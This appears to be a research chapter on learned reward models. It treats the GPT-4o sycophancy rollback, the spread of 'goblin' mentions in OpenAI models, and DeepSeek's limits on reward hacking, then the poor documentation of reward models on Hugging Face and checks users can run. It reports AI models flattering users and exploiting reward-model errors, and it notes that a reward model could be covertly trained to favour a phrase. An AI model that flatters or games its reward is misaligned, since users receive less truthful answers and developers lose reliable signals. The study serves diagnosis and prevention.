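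A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, while the user signal scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the honest answer leads by 0.4 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it trails by 0.2. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the honest answer by about 55 in the first case and divides them by about 7 in the second. These numbers are illustrative, because OpenAI has not published its weights or explained how it turned ratings into rewards.

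The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday had concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

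Before release, the update did well in offline evaluations and in an A/B test, in which a small share of users tried it. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone, but none named sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had to weigh these impressions against the favourable results, and it released the update.

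The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to the reward. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, a model trained on their ratings will look better on a test that counts those ratings. Ziegler and colleagues had warned of the same danger in 2019, when annotators from one vendor both trained and evaluated their summarisers.

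OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and committing to block a release over behavioural problems even when A/B results look good. It also planned an optional trial phase in which users could give feedback before release. In a shorter post earlier that week, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

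The episode fits evidence that annotators can pass on a bias towards agreement. Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* reports that optimising against preference models sometimes makes answers less truthful and more sycophantic, and attributes sycophancy partly to human judgements that favour it. As in HH-RLHF, the person who wrote the prompt also judged the answer, which may have added to the bias.

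It is less clear that this was over-optimisation, because the users in the A/B test approved of the new version. The user signal may have predicted ratings well, in which case the mistake was to treat ratings as a measure of quality. OpenAI has not published a comparison of the update with and without the new signal, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The case is therefore good evidence that the release tests missed sycophancy, but weaker evidence that thumbs ratings caused it.

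### Goblins

The best-documented case from 2026 concerns a harmless verbal habit. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly familiar in conversation, and the company began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the company to include them. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but this did not seem especially alarming at the time.

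The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found that it was concentrated in responses that used "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. The Nerdy option instructed the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, so they had about 78 times as many mentions, on average, as other responses.

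The Nerdy prompt could explain some of this, since it asked for playful language. To find out whether training had also contributed, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the outputs with these words higher in 76.2% of the data sets examined.

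OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. But during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in responses without the prompt as in responses with it, though from a lower starting point. The same network weights produce both kinds of response, so an update that makes a word more likely under one prompt can make it more likely under others.

Later training probably spread the habit further. OpenAI reuses some of its models' outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and a search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many instances of both words. The words "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" were also overrepresented, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

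OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured the words and filtered them from the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It never had a Nerdy option, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI added an instruction not to mention them to Codex's prompt.

This is stronger evidence than the GPT-4o account because OpenAI compared the scores of outputs for the same task and found that the Nerdy reward favored those that mentioned goblins. The word itself may not have raised the scores, since an output that mentions a goblin may be more playful in other ways. Adding the word to otherwise identical outputs, much as Kumar and colleagues added statements of identity, would show whether it did. OpenAI doesn't say whether the reward came from a model trained on preference pairs or from a language model that graded responses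 against a description, so the case may be better evidence about learned rewards in general than about small preference data sets.

In Chen and colleagues' experiment with planted preferences, reinforcement learning passed on a reward model's bias only weakly, but they studied a single round of training. OpenAI's models went through several rounds, with outputs from one stage used as examples for another, and a weak bias can build up that way.

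### Limiting the number of training steps

Other developers have limited the use of a preference reward after seeing policies exploit it. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, trained mostly with automatic checks on mathematics, code and logic. For general requests, the team trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 preference pairs. An earlier DeepSeek model labeled the pairs, judging each one four times with the responses in random order. The team kept only pairs with a clear difference in average score, and matched the lengths of chosen and rejected responses across the data set.

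These steps addressed position and length biases, but did not make the reward safe to optimise for long. Guo and colleagues found that more training against it could lead to reward hacking, where the policy earns reward by exploiting the reward model's errors. They therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning. This is a form of early stopping, consistent with Gao and colleagues' finding that true quality peaks and then falls as optimisation continues.

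The short final stage still raised the model's score on ArenaHard, a chat benchmark graded by a language model, from 75.6 to 92.3. Its score on a mathematics competition rose only from 78.1 to 79.8. Some of the gain on ArenaHard may reflect a tendency of language-model judges to rate the same kinds of answers highly. The team had used that benchmark's prompt format when it prompted the earlier model to label the preference pairs.

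### How much outsiders can check

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give a common explanation for such behaviour. A reward reduces many human aims to one number, which still reflects surface traits that go with high scores. The policy then amplifies those traits because they are easier to produce than better work. Copied sentences, flattery and goblins all fit this explanation, but it is broad enough to fit almost any bad habit after the fact, so these cases do little to test it.

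The cases also can't show how often rewards cause problems. Developers decide which failures to explain, and they are more likely to investigate the ones that users notice. Mentions of goblins are easy to count, but the effects of a reward model that slightly favours confident wrong answers, as those in Fein and colleagues' audit did, would be harder to notice in conversations.

Public attention seems to influence what companies disclose. Willison (2025), a software developer, criticised OpenAI's first post on sycophancy as "relatively thin", then welcomed a longer one, comparing it to a good post-mortem of a service outage. In the goblin case, outsiders found the symptom before OpenAI explained it. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reproduces a 28 April post by the academic Ethan Mollick about the instruction in the Codex prompt.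 OpenAI published its account the next day.

Outsiders could see that instruction, but they can't run the Nerdy reward on their own examples or retrain GPT-4o without the thumbs signal. The 2019 project is easier to examine because OpenAI released code, smaller trained models and some of the human labels. OpenAI hasn't said how much feedback it used for the rewards in the two later cases.

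## Reward models with undocumented training data and intended use

Developers also publish reward models that outsiders can run but know almost nothing about. On Hugging Face, which hosts the largest public collection of AI models, a model can have a model card, a page that should explain its training data, intended use, test results and limits. One card, titled *reward-model*, describes the model as a version of Qwen2-0.5B, a small language model from Alibaba, fine-tuned "on an unknown dataset". The sections for the model's description, intended uses and data contain only the words "More information needed".

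A reward model is no harder to use when its training data and intended use are undocumented. According to *reward trainer*, a documentation page for the training library TRL, a developer can use a reward model from Hugging Face in reinforcement learning by typing its name into one line of code.

### Where the standard phrases come from

The training software writes these phrases. Hugging Face's Transformers library can generate a model card from the information it has about a training run. It fills in the data set's name if it has one, and otherwise writes "an unknown dataset". It always puts "More information needed" under the three descriptive headings. At the top, it adds a hidden comment with a request that the developer proofread and complete the card.

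"Unknown" therefore means that the software did not identify the dataset, though the developer may know it well. When the code looks for a name, it ignores data loaded from common file types such as CSV, JSON and Parquet, so the card for a model trained on a carefully prepared file contains the same phrase. If the data is in memory without a recorded name, the card reads "the None dataset". Another card, titled *reward-model*, has this wording.

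The data set named on a card may not be the one used for training. The code that generates the card takes the name from the evaluation data, and uses the training data only if there is no evaluation data. It also copies the base model's licence when the developer doesn't choose one.

TRL now generates shorter cards. Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling*, the library's guide to training reward models, calls the generated card a draft. The data set's name is an optional setting that is empty by default. *Model Card for HW2-reward*, which TRL generated in 2025 or later, has no test results and no headings for data or intended use, so readers no longer see that this information is missing. Its licence field contains the placeholder "license", and its sample code loads the model as a text generator, although a reward model returns a score instead of text. *Model Card for trainer_output*, from the same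 library, names its data set and has sample code that prints a score, so an automatic card can be useful when the software has the right information.

Many of these models are probably exercises or trial runs that nobody meant for others to use, but a user who finds a model through a search can't tell whether it is one of these.

### Two cards read closely

Automatic cards record the training settings, which a reader can use to estimate how much data the developer had. The second card below, *reward_model*, describes a model built on DistilRoBERTa, a small language model with 82 million parameters.

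| | Qwen2-0.5B card | DistilRoBERTa card |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs per training step | 64 | 32 |
| Last recorded step | 950 | 500 |
| Share of the data covered by then | 0.9804 | 0.1 |
| Estimated size of the data set | 62,000 pairs | 160,000 pairs |
| Estimated number of test pairs | 1,000 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 72.7% | 45% |
| Loss | 0.522 | 0.718 |

The Qwen2 model had been trained on 950 × 64 = 60,800 pairs after 0.9804 of a full pass through the data, so a full pass takes about 62,000 pairs. The original set may have been larger, because TRL's reward trainer discards pairs above a length limit, which is 1,024 tokens by default. The test set may have had 1,000 pairs, since none of the accuracies in this card's training log has more than three decimals. If so, the 95% margin of error is 2.8 points.

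The Qwen2 model reached 68.8% accuracy after only 50 steps, or 3,200 pairs. With a twentieth of the data, it had gained over four fifths of its eventual lead over random guessing. From step 400 onwards, accuracy varied between 72.2% and 73.1%, which could easily be chance. More pairs of the same kind would probably have helped little.

It is much harder to work out which kind of pairs they were. The total is close to the 63,967 prompts in UltraFeedback, and a popular version of that data set keeps one pair per prompt. But it is also close to the 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries that OpenAI collected. Both matches are based on size alone. The model's 72.7% accuracy measures agreement with GPT-4's ratings of answers to general requests if the data was UltraFeedback, or with paid contractors' judgments of summaries if it was the Reddit set. In the Reddit case, the accuracy is perhaps ten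 points below the best possible. Running the model on pairs from both sets might settle the question.

The DistilRoBERTa run ended after a tenth of a pass through the training data. The model saw 16,000 pairs, so the whole set held about 160,000, or between 152,000 and 168,000 allowing for rounding. HH-RLHF has about 162,000 pairs, which fits that range, but again this is only an inference. A reader who identified the data set but didn't check how much of it was used would think the model learned from ten times as many comparisons as it did.

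The model's accuracy of 45% is consistent with guessing. The accuracies in this log have at most two decimals, which suggests 100 test pairs and a standard error of 5 points, so a model that guessed would score 45% or lower quite often. Accuracy ranged from 44% to 55% over ten checks during training, which is also about what guessing would produce. If the developer had kept the version with the highest accuracy, the card would list 55% for a model that was probably no better.

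The loss is also worse than the 0.693 a model would get by scoring every response equally. A model would get about 0.718 if it gave one response in every pair a 57% chance of winning and was right 45% of the time. So the scores differ between responses, but there is no sign that the differences reflect quality. A policy trained on these scores would still learn to produce whatever scored higher.

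The third card, the one with "the None dataset", describes a model built on another published reward model. The developer trained it further on about 18,600 pairs, in two passes. Its scores therefore depend on at least two sets of preferences, and the card identifies neither. The card gives a loss of 0.508 and no accuracy. That loss is lower than the Qwen2 model's, but the two can't be meaningfully compared, since a data set with more clear-cut pairs produces a lower loss.

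### How common missing documentation is

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, collected the metadata of all 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face in August 2025. The metadata listed a training data set for only 7.1% of the models and a base model for 29.6%. These figures probably overstate the problem for models that people use, because the total includes abandoned experiments, and developers can name the data in a model card's text without filling in the metadata. Among models with at least one "like" and the models they descend from, the team could link about 26% to a data set, including data sets listed only for an ancestor.

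*Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025), by Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, reports similar results from four people who inspected the cards of the 500 most downloaded sentiment analysis models, which sort text into positive, negative and neutral. About 68% of the cards had no information on training data, 96% had none on bias, risks and limitations, and 99% had none on unsuitable uses.

The last figure depends heavily on the sample. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) found some mention of out-of-scope use in roughly 60 of 100 Hugging Face model cards. They chose models of many types and sizes and counted even superficial mentions. They also found usage information under 97 different headings, so users may not find it even when developers have provided it.

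Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) report in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that 99.6% of the 500 most downloaded open-weight models in January 2026 had a model card and 85.0% had an explicit licence, but only 21.2% had a policy on acceptable use. They also report that 75.2% had safety-related information. That figure is probably too high, because they searched for keywords that included "capabilities" and "availability", which are common in purely technical text. They say that developers rarely disclose AI feedback and imitated preferences in a standard way, but don't give a rate.

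None of these teams reports separate figures for reward models, so their work does not show what share of reward models lack a description of the preference data. The general rates suggest that the share is large.

Developers mostly blame incomplete documentation on a lack of time. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier et al., 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish language models and 95 who use them in software. Of the publishers, 22% said they fully document more than four fifths of their models. About two thirds said time pressure often or always gets in the way, and 28% said the same about the lack of a clear standard. Proprietary data was named by 13%, unlike in the large commercial projects, where vendors' contracts often forbid publication. About 7% of invited publishers took part, and those who care about documentation may have been more willing to answer.

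### What the missing facts would tell a user

A reward model returns a score for any text, including text in a language or on a subject that its training pairs never covered, and the score alone does not show whether the model is extrapolating. A user who knew that the pairs were all English summaries would expect unreliable scores for Spanish poetry or computer code. The Allen Institute for AI's card for one of its reward models, *OLMo-2-1124-7B-RM*, at least lists the language as primarily English.

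Users who know the data set's name can also find out what its annotators meant by "better". A user who wants to reward truthful answers needs to know whether the annotators put helpfulness first, as InstructGPT's did. A developer who forgot to reverse the recorded choices in HH-RLHF's harmlessness pairs would produce a reward model that favours harm. Kadasi and colleagues found a simpler version of the problem in 23% of the sentiment models they studied, which returned labels such as "Label0" with no indication of which one meant "positive".

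Without the training data, a user also can't check whether it overlaps with a benchmark. In 2024, Skywork released a second version of its preference collection, removing about 5,000 of the original 82,000 pairs because their prompts overlapped with RewardBench. Outsiders could check the overlap because Skywork had published the data.

Suppose a reward model gets 75% of new questions right, but a fifth of the benchmark's questions were in its training data and it has memorized their answers. Its score will be $0.8 \times 75\% + 0.2 \times 100\% = 80\%$. The extra five points are larger than the gap between many competing models, but they don't make the model more useful to a user.

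Overlap between training and test data can also inflate the accuracy reported in an automatic card. In HH-RLHF, several comparisons usually come from the same conversation, so if a developer sets aside 1,000 pairs at random, nearly every test pair will share most of its conversation with a training pair. Setting aside whole conversations avoids this, but a card that refers only to "the evaluation set" doesn't show which method the developer used.

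The licence may also leave out the preference data. When the software copies the licence from the base model, it reflects only the terms for the original network. Data sets' own licences are often incomplete too. Jewitt and colleagues found the full licence text in only 3.5% of data sets labelled with one of three common permissive licences, which they argue leaves the right to reuse such data legally uncertain. HH-RLHF is labelled with the MIT licence but doesn't include its text. The OLMo card is more helpful because it warns that the training data includes other companies' model outputs, so Google's terms for its Gemma models also apply.

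Finally, someone could have deliberately trained a reward model to favour responses with a particular phrase or opinion, and a user with no record of the training data would be unlikely to notice.

### Use outside the intended purpose

If a card doesn't state what a reward model is for, a user may wrongly assume that a high score means a response is good in every respect. The accuracy of Siththaranjan and colleagues' helpfulness-only model on ordinary helpfulness pairs was almost exactly the figure in the Qwen2 card, but the model did slightly worse than chance at choosing the safer of two answers to a jailbreak prompt. Their harmlessness-only model was just as poor at judging helpfulness.

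A safety filter usually blocks every response below a fixed score, which is a further problem because each prompt's scores can include a different arbitrary constant. Suppose that, for a question about making a weapon, a refusal scores −1 and a set of instructions scores 1. A filter that blocks everything below 0 would block the refusal and let the instructions through. Even if the reward model ranked the refusal higher, at 1.5, the filter would let both through.

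Researchers and companies also use reward models as evaluation metrics, for instance to decide which of two chatbots is better. The arbitrary constants cancel out if both chatbots answer the same prompts, but the reward model's biases remain. If it overrates long answers, it will give the more verbose chatbot an advantage. The comparison is least reliable when one of the chatbots was optimised against the same reward model. In Gans's example, the learned reward kept rising under heavy optimisation while true quality fell, so the metric would rank the worst policy highest.

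### Checks a user can run

A user can test an undocumented reward model in a day or two. The table gives reasonable sample sizes, with 95% margins of error.

| Check | Sample | What the sample can show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction and input format | 20 obvious pairs | Guessing gets 18 or more right about once in 5,000 tries |
| Accuracy on the intended task | 400 pairs labelled by the user | ±4.5 points at 70% accuracy |
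| Length | 400 responses | Correlation to within about ±0.1 |
| Rewording | 200 responses, two versions each | ±7 points around an even split |
| Best-of-64 winners | 50 prompts | A 92% chance of seeing a flaw that affects 5% of winners |

The obvious pairs, such as a correct answer and a string of nonsense, catch basic mistakes. A reward model's input format may include special markers around each turn of a conversation, and its scores may be poor without them. The OLMo card gives the input format, but the automatic cards don't.

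The 400 labelled pairs are the most important check. They should use the prompts and language model the user plans to work with, because accuracy on other people's pairs may not carry over. Labelling them takes about seven hours at one minute per pair. With 100 pairs, the margin of error would be 9 points, too wide to distinguish a decent reward model from a mediocre one, and 1,000 pairs would narrow it to 2.8 points. A second person should label some of the same pairs, since disagreement between people limits the accuracy any model can reach.

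An average over 400 pairs can hide poor performance on rare but important requests. If a tenth of the pairs concern safety, the margin of error for those 40 is about 14 percentage points. Using a reward model as a safety filter therefore requires a separate test on pairs of harmful and safe responses. Even if the model made no errors on 300 such pairs, that would show only that its error rate is probably below 1%.

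The length check needs no labels. The user scores several responses to each prompt and measures whether longer ones tend to score higher within each prompt. Since longer answers may be better, the user should compare the result with the labelled pairs. If people chose the longer response in 55% of those pairs and the reward model scored it higher in 70%, the model probably overrates length.

For the rewording check, the user changes one feature that shouldn't affect the score and counts how often the score goes up. The auditors who added statements of identity or translated responses into another dialect did this. If the change has no effect on average, the score should rise about half the time. A user can test several features relevant to the application this way, such as spelling mistakes if many customers write in a second language.

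Reading best-of-n winners can reveal flaws that the user didn't think to test. The user samples 64 responses to each of 50 prompts and reads the highest-scoring one beside a randomly chosen one. If the winners keep apologising or inventing sources, the reward model probably favours those habits. This method optimises only moderately against the reward model, with a KL divergence of about 3.2, and reinforcement learning often goes much further. A developer who trains a policy should therefore keep reading its responses as training continues.

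### Whether testing can replace documentation

Users who run these checks arguably don't need a model card. They have to test documented models too, because no developer can anticipate every application. The OLMo card lists the base model, licence and sources of further information, but its long table of results covers the language models in the series and doesn't include the reward model's accuracy.

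Kadasi and colleagues also found only a weak relationship between how complete a model's card is and how well the model performs. The rank correlation was between 0.15 and 0.23 on six of their seven tests, and practically zero on the seventh.

A description of the training data can still help a user predict where a model will work, even if it doesn't make the model better. In the same study, the models' reported F1 scores averaged 0.74, where 1 is perfect, but their average on 1,000 new Reddit comments was 0.41. Some of the drop may come from uncertain labels, since the people who labelled the comments agreed only moderately. But most of the comments came from political forums, and a user who knew that a model had been trained on product reviews would have had reason to expect it to do worse on them.

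A user needs about 30,000 tests to have a 95% chance of seeing an error that affects one prompt in 10,000. Testing also can't establish which licence applies, and it can't show whether a benchmark score is inflated unless the user writes new questions. Documentation also makes testing more efficient. If a card states that the data contains no harmful requests, the user knows to test those first.

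Users may also duplicate each other's work. The Qwen2 card shows 107 downloads in a month. If each came from a different person who spent seven hours labelling pairs, the total would be about 750 hours. Many downloads are surely automatic or casual, so the real figure is far lower, but the developer could have named the data set in a minute.

Ajibode and colleagues surveyed software developers, who said that when a model's documentation is missing, they search other sites, run small experiments, ask other users or switch to another model. One said that if important information was still missing, they would use the model only as an experimental baseline. That seems a sensible rule for reward models. An undocumented one is adequate for a class exercise or for comparing training methods, but a poor choice for training a product or filtering harmful content. Testing can reduce the risk, but it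 is best used in addition to documentation.

### What standards and rules ask for

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, and Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, which describe how a data set was collected, what it contains and what it is suitable for. In *Building a model card*, Hugging Face encourages developers to write a card, calling it arguably as important as the model files, but notes that they can publish a model without one.

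Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* has fields for a one- or two-sentence description of the training data, ideally with a link to a fuller one, and for a list of foreseeable misuses, but none for who compared the responses, what instructions they followed or how often they agreed. A developer could therefore complete the template without documenting most of what determines a reward model's behaviour.

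Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to give documentation to companies that build on them. An official form for this covers the characteristics and origin of the training data, which could include preference data. But Chae and colleagues explain that the Act exempts free and open-source models from this duty unless they pose systemic risk, which the law presumes above $10^{25}$ training operations. A small, openly licensed reward model would be far below that threshold, and it probably isn't a general-purpose model anyway, since it only returns scores.

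Chae and colleagues propose a more detailed card on which developers would state whether preference feedback came from people, an AI system or both. Developers who used an AI system would name it and state how much of its feedback people had checked. Such a card would have shown users of the Qwen2 model whether GPT-4 had supplied the preferences. However, the proposed card is meant for language models and doesn't cover annotators' instructions or agreement. A datasheet for the preference data could record both, but users can find it only if the reward model's card names the data set.
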